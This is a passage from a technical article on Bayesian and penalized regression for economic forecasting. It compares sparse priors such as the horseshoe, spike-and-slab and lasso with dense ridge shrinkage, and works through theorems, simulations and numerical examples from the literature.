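Both sides agree that the data rarely show which predictors are useful, with murder rates as the main exception. Fava and Lopes also see a recognizable group of predictors in the equity data when the slab has heavy tails. Their selection of seven predictors for industrial production depends on setting d = 4, a value they chose rather than estimated from the data.

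Correlation between economic series is the main obstacle to telling whether the data are sparse. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) describes research from 2008 in which the lasso forecast about as well as ridge but selected an unstable set of predictors. The selected predictors are therefore a poor guide to what drives the economy, even if the forecasts are good.

### What forecasts best

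A sparse model can forecast well even if the true model is dense. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025), a paper on the lasso in genetic and other biological data, shows how. When a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and all the predictors, every coefficient may differ from zero, but a handful of predictors can stand in for the factors. Good forecasts are therefore not evidence that the predictors a model leaves out are irrelevant, or proof that all the ones it includes matter.

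Recent tests on new data give mixed results. *Forward Regression via Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization for Ultra-High Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) forecasts the federal funds rate one month ahead from a large set of US monthly series covering 1962 to 2019. A version of the lasso that selected an average of 27 predictors forecast worse than methods that selected about four. This result favors small selected models over larger ones, but it doesn't compare selecting a few predictors with shrinking them all. Interest rates move slowly and closely together, so a few series may be enough to forecast them but not industrial production.

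Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about asset prices. Both estimate a stochastic discount factor, a combination of risk factors that explains why some assets earn higher average returns than others. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) averages over models with a beta prior on each factor's inclusion probability, much like Giannone and colleagues, and finds strong support for a dense combination. With a prior that favors sparse models, the average priced assets less accurately, although it still did better than earlier models, particularly out of sample.

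*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) uses a much larger set of candidate factors, far more than it has observations. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. With fewer candidates, the dense version did better than the sparse one. With the largest set, the sparse version had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, against 3.53 for the dense version, and smaller pricing errors. The gap in Sharpe ratios is small, but the sparse version kept improving as the set grew, while the dense version leveled off. A larger set is more likely to contain a few factors that summarize the rest, so whether a sparse model does better may depend on which candidates the researcher supplies.

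## When the sparsity assumption fails

Forecasters can seldom tell from economic data how many predictors matter, so those who use a sparse prior should know how much accuracy they lose when the true model is dense. The loss depends mainly on the size of each coefficient relative to its standard error. Statisticians have proved that some sparse priors forecast about as well as any method can, but only under conditions that VARs do not meet.

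### The same signal in one coefficient or in a hundred

Suppose an equation has 100 uncorrelated predictors with unit variance, and each least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.2. This is roughly what 400 observations and an error variance of 16 would give. The squared true coefficients sum to 1, but the number of nonzero coefficients varies.

Because the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, errors in the coefficients raise the expected squared forecast error by the sum of their squares. This increase is 100 × 0.04 = 4 for least squares and 1 when every coefficient is set to zero.

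Ridge multiplies every estimate by 1 − κ, which gives a total squared error of

(1 − κ)² · 4 + κ² · 1

The minimum error is 0.80, at κ = 0.8. As in Dicker's setting, the formula depends only on the total signal, so ridge has this error no matter how many coefficients carry the signal.

A simple threshold rule keeps an estimate unchanged if it lies more than three standard errors from zero and drops it otherwise, which is a crude version of selection by inclusion probability. The lasso is a compromise between ridge and this rule, since it moves every estimate a fixed distance towards zero and drops those that would cross it. The table gives the total squared error of the three methods. Ridge and the lasso use the best setting for each row, which no forecaster would know in advance.

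| True coefficients | Threshold at three standard errors | Best ridge | Best lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equal to 1, the rest zero | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Four equal to 0.5, the rest zero | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| All 100 equal to 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

In the first row, the large coefficient is five standard errors from zero, so the threshold rule almost always keeps it. About two thirds of the remaining error comes from useless predictors that pass the threshold by chance. In the last row, every coefficient is half a standard error from zero. The rule drops nearly all of them and keeps the few whose estimates are far too large, so it does worse than forecasting the mean.

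The formulas behind the table come from *The Risk of Machine Learning* (Abadie and Kasy, 2017). In its model, a share of the coefficients are exactly zero and the others come from a normal distribution. Ridge does best when no coefficients are zero. The threshold rule does best when many are zero and the others lie well away from zero, and the lasso does best in between. Abadie and Kasy also prove that the best rule of this kind is a posterior mean whose prior matches the actual distribution of the coefficients. Any other rule adds error equal to its average squared distance from this one. Even with many true zeros, the best rule in this model does not set any estimate exactly to zero.

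Abadie and Kasy found that the best method differed across three economic datasets. Ridge had the lowest estimated error for the effects of US locations on children's later earnings, which showed no sign of sparsity. The threshold rule was best for the reactions of arms manufacturers' share prices to conflicts in countries under embargo, and the lasso was best for a flexible wage equation. Their analysis applies to forecasting only after a researcher makes the predictors uncorrelated, which can turn a sparse model into a dense one.

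### What the theorems prove

The main theorems on forecasting with sparse priors concern a simpler problem than a VAR. Each of K coefficients β_j has one estimate b_j, and these estimates are independent and normally distributed around β_j with a standard error of 1. The forecaster gives a distribution for one new observation per coefficient, and that observation is normally distributed around β_j with variance r. At most k coefficients are nonzero, and k/K tends to zero as K grows.

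The loss is the expected log predictive score that the forecaster gives up by not knowing the coefficients. In 2015 Mukherjee and Johnstone derived the smallest loss that any method can guarantee, whatever the non-zero coefficients are. For large K it is about

k/(1 + r) · ln(K/k)

With 441 coefficients, 22 of them non-zero, and r = 1, this benchmark is 33 points. A flat prior loses ½·ln(1 + 1/r) per coefficient, or 153 points in total.

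Ročková (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression*, shows that a Laplace prior cannot stay within a fixed multiple of the benchmark as K grows. The cause is the same compromise over τ that Carvalho and colleagues described. Ignoring constants, her bounds for the example require a prior standard deviation below about 0.08 for the zeros and above about 1.2 for the rest, and one Laplace distribution cannot meet both requirements.

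A spike-and-slab prior can, because it switches between the two. With an exact-zero spike, a Laplace slab of fixed width and prior odds of inclusion equal to k/K, Ročková proves that the loss is at most five times the benchmark plus a constant. This result concerns growth rates and is no help at the size of the example, where five times the benchmark is 165 points, more than the flat prior loses.

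Zhai and Ročková (2026), in *Horseshoe Predictive Inference*, prove a sharper result for the horseshoe. If the forecaster knows k and sets τ to k/K, or slightly higher, the loss divided by the benchmark tends to 1. Piironen and Vehtari's rule of thumb gives almost the same τ. Convergence may be slow, however. With τ = k/K, the leading term of the upper bound exceeds the benchmark by the factor

1 + 2/√(π·ln(K/k))

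This is 1.65 in the example, and K/k would have to reach about 10⁵⁵ to bring it down to 1.1. The horseshoe's actual loss may be much closer to the benchmark than the bound is.

Both papers also cover the more realistic case in which the forecaster does not know k, but their theorems then require every non-zero coefficient to be large. With 441 coefficients, the minimum is 7.8 standard errors in Ročková's theorem for a spike-and-slab prior with an estimated q, and 8.5 in the horseshoe theorem. Without this condition, the error bound for the spike-and-slab prior contains ln K instead of ln(K/k), which doubles the bound in the example. The horseshoe theorem also uses an exponential prior for τ with mean 1/K, whereas VAR studies usually use a half-Cauchy prior.

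Ročková extends the spike-and-slab result to regressions with more predictors than observations, but still assumes independent errors with known variance. In a VAR, the predictors are past values of the outcomes, the error variances are unknown and often change, and the coefficients on each variable's own lags are usually dense. The theorems explain why spikes and heavy tails are useful, but they do not show that a horseshoe VAR will forecast better than a VAR with a Minnesota prior.

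The shape of the slab can matter as well. Castillo and Szabó (2020), in *Spike and slab empirical Bayes sparse credible sets*, review a result for spike-and-slab priors whose q maximizes the marginal likelihood. The posterior concentrates around the true coefficients at the best possible rate with a Cauchy slab, but it can be too spread out with a Laplace slab, by a factor that grows without limit. This does not contradict Ročková's results, which concern forecast distributions and either a q matched to the true sparsity or a beta prior for q.

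### Why signals of middling size are hardest

A coefficient two or three standard errors from zero is too small to detect reliably, but leaving it out adds substantial error. The table gives the expected squared error of the threshold rule and of ridge with κ = 0.8 for a single coefficient, as a multiple of the least-squares error.

| True coefficient, in standard errors | Threshold at three standard errors | Ridge, κ = 0.8 |
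|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 16.0 |

Selection does the most damage to coefficients near the threshold, which it keeps in about half of samples. A coefficient two standard errors from zero passes the threshold only 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two standard errors would keep it half the time, but would also include four or five of 99 useless predictors by chance.

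A continuous prior has the same difficulty, and its intervals may not show it. *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe* (van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2016) divides the true coefficients into three ranges in the independent-estimates setting. When τ is small, horseshoe intervals cover nearly all coefficients that are at most about τ in size, and nearly all that exceed √(2·ln(1/τ)) standard errors. The intervals miss coefficients between these two ranges, even if the forecaster widens them by any fixed factor.

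In the 100-predictor example, if the forecaster expects one useful predictor, τ should be about 0.01 standard errors. The upper limit for reliable coverage is then about 3 standard errors, or 0.6. Suppose a coefficient and its estimate are both 0.4. The posterior puts about 97% of its weight close to zero, and the 95% interval ends at about 0.06. The interval reaches 0.4 only if the estimate exceeds about 0.55, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 22% of samples.

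A better prior could move this gap but could not remove it. An interval method is honest if it covers the truth at the stated rate for every possible set of coefficients. Van der Pas and colleagues cite a proof that an honest region for all K coefficients must have a squared width of order √K, even when the truth is very sparse. A method that takes full advantage of sparsity gives regions with a squared width of order k·ln(K/k), which is far smaller when k is small. *Contributed Discussion to Uncertainty Quantification for the Horseshoe* (Yoo, 2017) concludes that any method that adapts to sparsity has to give up on some signals permanently. Yoo adds that the horseshoe's intervals do best for coefficients that are truly zero, where they are short and have high coverage.

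Castillo and Szabó find a similar trade-off in q for spike-and-slab priors. If q is too low, the joint region for all the coefficients misses the true values when the signals are between an eighth and a quarter of the selection threshold. If q is much higher, coverage is good but the region is wider than necessary. Intervals based on the unshrunk estimates have their nominal coverage for every coefficient, but sparsity does not make them narrower.

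The consequences are probably milder for forecasting than for interpretation. The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the error variance. When a model estimates the variance instead, the residuals absorb most of the effects that the prior wrongly shrinks away. The forecast distribution can then have about the right width even though the coefficient intervals are wrong. The point forecast still loses what the wrongly shrunk predictors could have contributed.

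### A common factor behind the predictors

Many economic series rise and fall together because they respond to the same business cycle. In *Bayesian Factor-adjusted Sparse Regression*, Fan, Jiang and Sun (2019) argue that this makes sparsity implausible, because a common factor that affects the outcome gives many predictors some forecasting power.

Suppose each of 100 predictors is the sum of one factor f and independent noise, x_j = f + u_j, and the outcome is y = f + ε, where f, u_j and ε all have variance 1. The best forecast from the predictors gives each the same coefficient, 1/101, or about 0.01. With 400 observations, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.05, so every coefficient is a fifth of a standard error from zero. Together, though, the predictors recover 99% of the variance of the factor, and any five of them recover 83%.

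Ridge does well here, although no coefficient is individually detectable. Giannone and colleagues point out that ridge amounts to a regression on the principal components that shrinks the most important components least. In the example, the sum of the predictors has 100 times the variance of the sum of their separate noises, so the data are very informative about its effect. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01 for each coefficient, ridge keeps 80% of the estimated effect in that direction and 4% in each of the other 99 directions. Ridge adds about 0.04 to the expected squared forecast error, compared with about 0.17 for a model with five predictors and 0.33 for least squares.

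Ridge would do less well if one predictor also had a large effect of its own. Fan and colleagues therefore regress the outcome on both the factors and the separate parts of the predictors:

y = Σ_i a_i·f_i + Σ_j β_j·u_j + ε

Each β_j has a spike-and-slab prior, but the factor coefficients a_i have only a slab, so they always stay in the model. If y = f + 0.5·u₁ + ε, the equation with factors has two non-zero coefficients, while the equation in the original predictors has 100. The ordinary regression is the special case in which the β_j determine the a_i, so adding factors makes the model more flexible.

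The factors are unobserved, so the method estimates them by principal components and then treats the estimates as data. Fan and colleagues call the result a pseudo-posterior because it is not the posterior for the full model. They prove that the estimation error of the coefficients shrinks at the rate √(k·ln K/T), as it would if the factors were observed. The proof requires a fixed number of factors and only weak correlation between the separate parts.

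In simulations, the method beat a lasso version and lost almost no performance when the predictors were uncorrelated. Choosing too many factors did little harm. An application to US bond returns also supported the method. The main drawback is probably the extra step of estimating the factors. The forecast distribution ignores the error in those estimates, and the factors that explain most of the predictors' variance need not be the ones that help forecast the outcome.

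### Near-copies of one series

Two series can also be so similar that we cannot separate their effects using the data. This hardly affects the averaged forecast, but any rule that assesses each predictor separately can fail. In the earlier example of two interest rates, each had an inclusion probability of 0.45, and the median probability model dropped both. If every model contains exactly one of three identical series, each has an inclusion probability of one third, so the median probability model drops all three even though the effect is certain to exist.

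Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, derive a replacement for the rule when predictors are uncorrelated except for a group of identical copies. They use a prior under which the number of copies in a model does not affect its fit. The best single model then includes one or more copies if the probability that at least one belongs exceeds one half, whatever their individual probabilities. If that joint probability is 0.9, dropping the group produces 0.9²/0.1², or 81, times as much error as keeping it. But this is the error from one effect only, so it may be a small part of the total in a model with many other uncertain predictors.

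Copies also distort the prior. With q = 0.5, five copies of a series give a prior probability of 97% that at least one is in the model. Each extra copy makes the series harder to exclude, even if it has little effect. Barbieri and colleagues write that any fixed q makes inclusion of the group more probable than exclusion beforehand, but their own formula shows that this need not be true for small q. With five copies, the prior odds are

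(1/(1 − q))⁵ − 1

This is 31 for q = 0.5 but only 0.29 for q = 0.05.

One remedy is to estimate q. With a uniform prior for q and four of the 100 other predictors in the model, the prior odds of including at least one of the five copies are about 0.28, compared with 0.05 for a single series. The group still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than with q = 0.5.

Another remedy is to give each copy a lower q, so that the group has the same prior probability of inclusion as any other predictor. With five copies and a target of 0.5, each copy gets a q of 0.13. This helps the averaged forecast but makes each copy even less likely to pass the one-half rule. The forecaster must also decide which series count as copies. Barbieri and colleagues see no general recipe for other patterns of correlation, and a VAR with several interest rates and four lags of each has many such patterns.

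The prior for the coefficients raises a similar problem. If each copy has an independent N(0, v) slab, a model with three copies gives their combined effect a variance of 3v, although it makes the same forecasts as a model with one copy. The g-prior, whose covariance is proportional to the inverse of X′X, avoids this, but it shrinks every direction equally, so it lacks ridge's advantage when a common factor drives the predictors.

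### Sparse in one set of variables, dense in another

As in the earlier principal-component example, the number of non-zero coefficients in a model of ordinary economic series depends on the choice of variables. Suppose GDP growth depends on the gap between the ten-year and the three-month interest rate, with a coefficient of 0.5. If the data contain the gap, the model needs one coefficient. If they contain the two rates instead, it needs two, 0.5 and −0.5. A response to average inflation over the past four quarters takes one coefficient if the data contain the average and four if they contain the quarterly rates.

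A change of units can lead a horseshoe with one global scale to treat a clear signal as noise, even though a zero coefficient stays zero in any units. Something similar can happen with the signal adaptive variable selector. Scaling every series to unit variance solves this problem but not the others.

The choice of baseline category also affects sparsity. Suppose 49 of 50 regions are alike and one differs. Only one regional coefficient is non-zero if the baseline is an ordinary region, but all 49 are if it is the unusual one. A baseline chosen at random would usually be an ordinary region, but Kolesár and colleagues point out that this doesn't keep the coefficients sparse if the effect is a step, for example between younger and older people. A separate indicator for each age then needs many non-zero coefficients, while a single indicator for being above the dividing age needs one. Prüser's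 prior for drifting coefficients deals with the same issue over time, because a single break makes only one quarterly change non-zero but shifts the level in every later quarter.

Kolesár and colleagues measure how rare sparse representations are by starting with a model that has one non-zero coefficient and rotating the predictors at random. Each rotation replaces the predictors with the same number of weighted sums of them, which leaves the least-squares forecasts unchanged. The new coefficients behave like independent normal draws, so a few of them rarely dominate the rest. With 50 predictors, the probability that a rotation produces another approximately sparse model is below 10⁻²¹.

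Researchers don't choose predictors by random rotation, so this figure overstates the practical risk. The paper's empirical examples are closer to normal practice. One is a study of whether the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War helped Black workers move into semi-skilled jobs. The sparsity-based estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on which redundant control variables the researcher dropped, with standard errors of about 0.13 to 0.15. The least-squares estimate stayed at 0.12. Of 47 surveyed papers that used sparsity-based methods, 76% did not describe the control variables precisely enough for readers to tell which version they had used.

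Kolesár and colleagues advise researchers who want to estimate the effect of one variable to use least squares unless the controls are nearly as numerous as the observations. When there are a fifth as many controls as observations, assuming sparsity typically reduces the standard error by only about 11%. This advice does not carry over to forecasting, because errors in all the coefficients affect the forecast. In the 100-predictor example, least squares did five times worse than ridge.

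Ridge has the advantage that rotating the predictors doesn't change its forecasts, because a rotation leaves independent normal priors with the same variance on all the coefficients unchanged. Horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors favor sparsity in one particular set of variables, so their forecasts can improve or worsen when the forecaster replaces those variables with combinations of them. Economic reasoning can sometimes justify the choice of variables, such as using the gap between two interest rates as a predictor.

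### Learning how sparse the model is

A forecaster who doubts the sparsity assumption can estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data. In the 100-predictor example, the squared estimates sum to about 5 on average, of which 4 is noise, so the forecaster can estimate ridge's κ as 4 divided by the observed sum. This raises the expected total squared error only from 0.80 to about 0.87.

Abadie and Kasy prove a general version of this result. When there are many coefficients, tuning ridge, the lasso or a threshold rule on the data gives nearly the error of the best setting, under fairly mild conditions. A forecaster can choose the setting by cross-validation or by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the squared error, and can also use the estimated errors to choose between the methods. This works because the total error averages over many coefficients, although the data may give little information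 about any single one.

Estimating the number of non-zero coefficients is harder, because weak signals look like noise. Zhai and Ročková simulated 500 coefficients, of which 50 were 10.6 standard errors from zero, 250 were 3.5 standard errors away, and 200 were zero. The table gives the log score lost by priors set for different numbers of non-zero coefficients and by priors that learned the number from the data.

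| Setting of the prior | Horseshoe | Spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|
| For all 300 non-zero coefficients | 105 | 118 |
| For the 50 strong ones only | 126 | 135 |
| For a single non-zero coefficient | 155 | 155 |
| Learned from the data | 122 | 134 |

Learning the sparsity level from the data recovered much of the loss from assuming extreme sparsity, but under both priors the estimate was close to what it would have been with only the 50 strong signals, and the 250 weaker ones hardly affected it. The prior for τ had a mean of 1/500, so this result reflects the prior's strong pull toward sparsity as well as the difficulty of the problem. When all the signals were strong, the spike-and-slab priors usually did better than the horseshoe.

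The forecaster can also learn the width of the slab along with the inclusion probability q, as Giannone and colleagues did for six economic data sets. Because that prior includes ridge regression as a special case, it protects better against error when many predictors matter, but q remains hard to estimate when the predictors explain little of the variation in the outcome.

### Adding a dense part to a sparse one

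A model with a single normal slab cannot easily accommodate a few large coefficients together with many small ones. One solution is to keep a minimum prior variance for every coefficient:

β_j ~ N(0, v₀ + γ_j·v)

This is SSVS with a spike wide enough to let small coefficients differ meaningfully from zero. The small coefficients get ridge-type shrinkage, and the large ones escape it. Giannone and colleagues note that the lava method, another combination of this kind, corresponds to local variances with a positive minimum.

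The gain from shrinking the small coefficients instead of dropping them depends on how informative the data are about them. Suppose one of the 100 coefficients is 0.8 and the other 99 are 0.06 each, so that the squares still add up to 1. A forecaster who knew which coefficient was large could leave it unshrunk and drop the rest, for a total squared error of 0.40. Shrinking the other 99 by ridge instead would reduce this only to 0.37. With four times as much data, dropping them would give 0.37 and shrinking them 0.27. Ridge on all 100 coefficients would give 0.80 with the original data and 0.50 with four times as much.

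Finding the large coefficient therefore matters much more in the smaller sample than adding the dense part, which becomes worthwhile as the data accumulate. In practice the forecaster also has to learn v₀, v and q from the same data, which reduces the gain. In Gruber and Kastner's simulations, where the dense effects were tiny, the grouped horseshoe without a dense part did almost as well as the Minnesota prior. An explicit dense part should help most when many small effects point in the same direction, as they do when a common factor drives the predictors.
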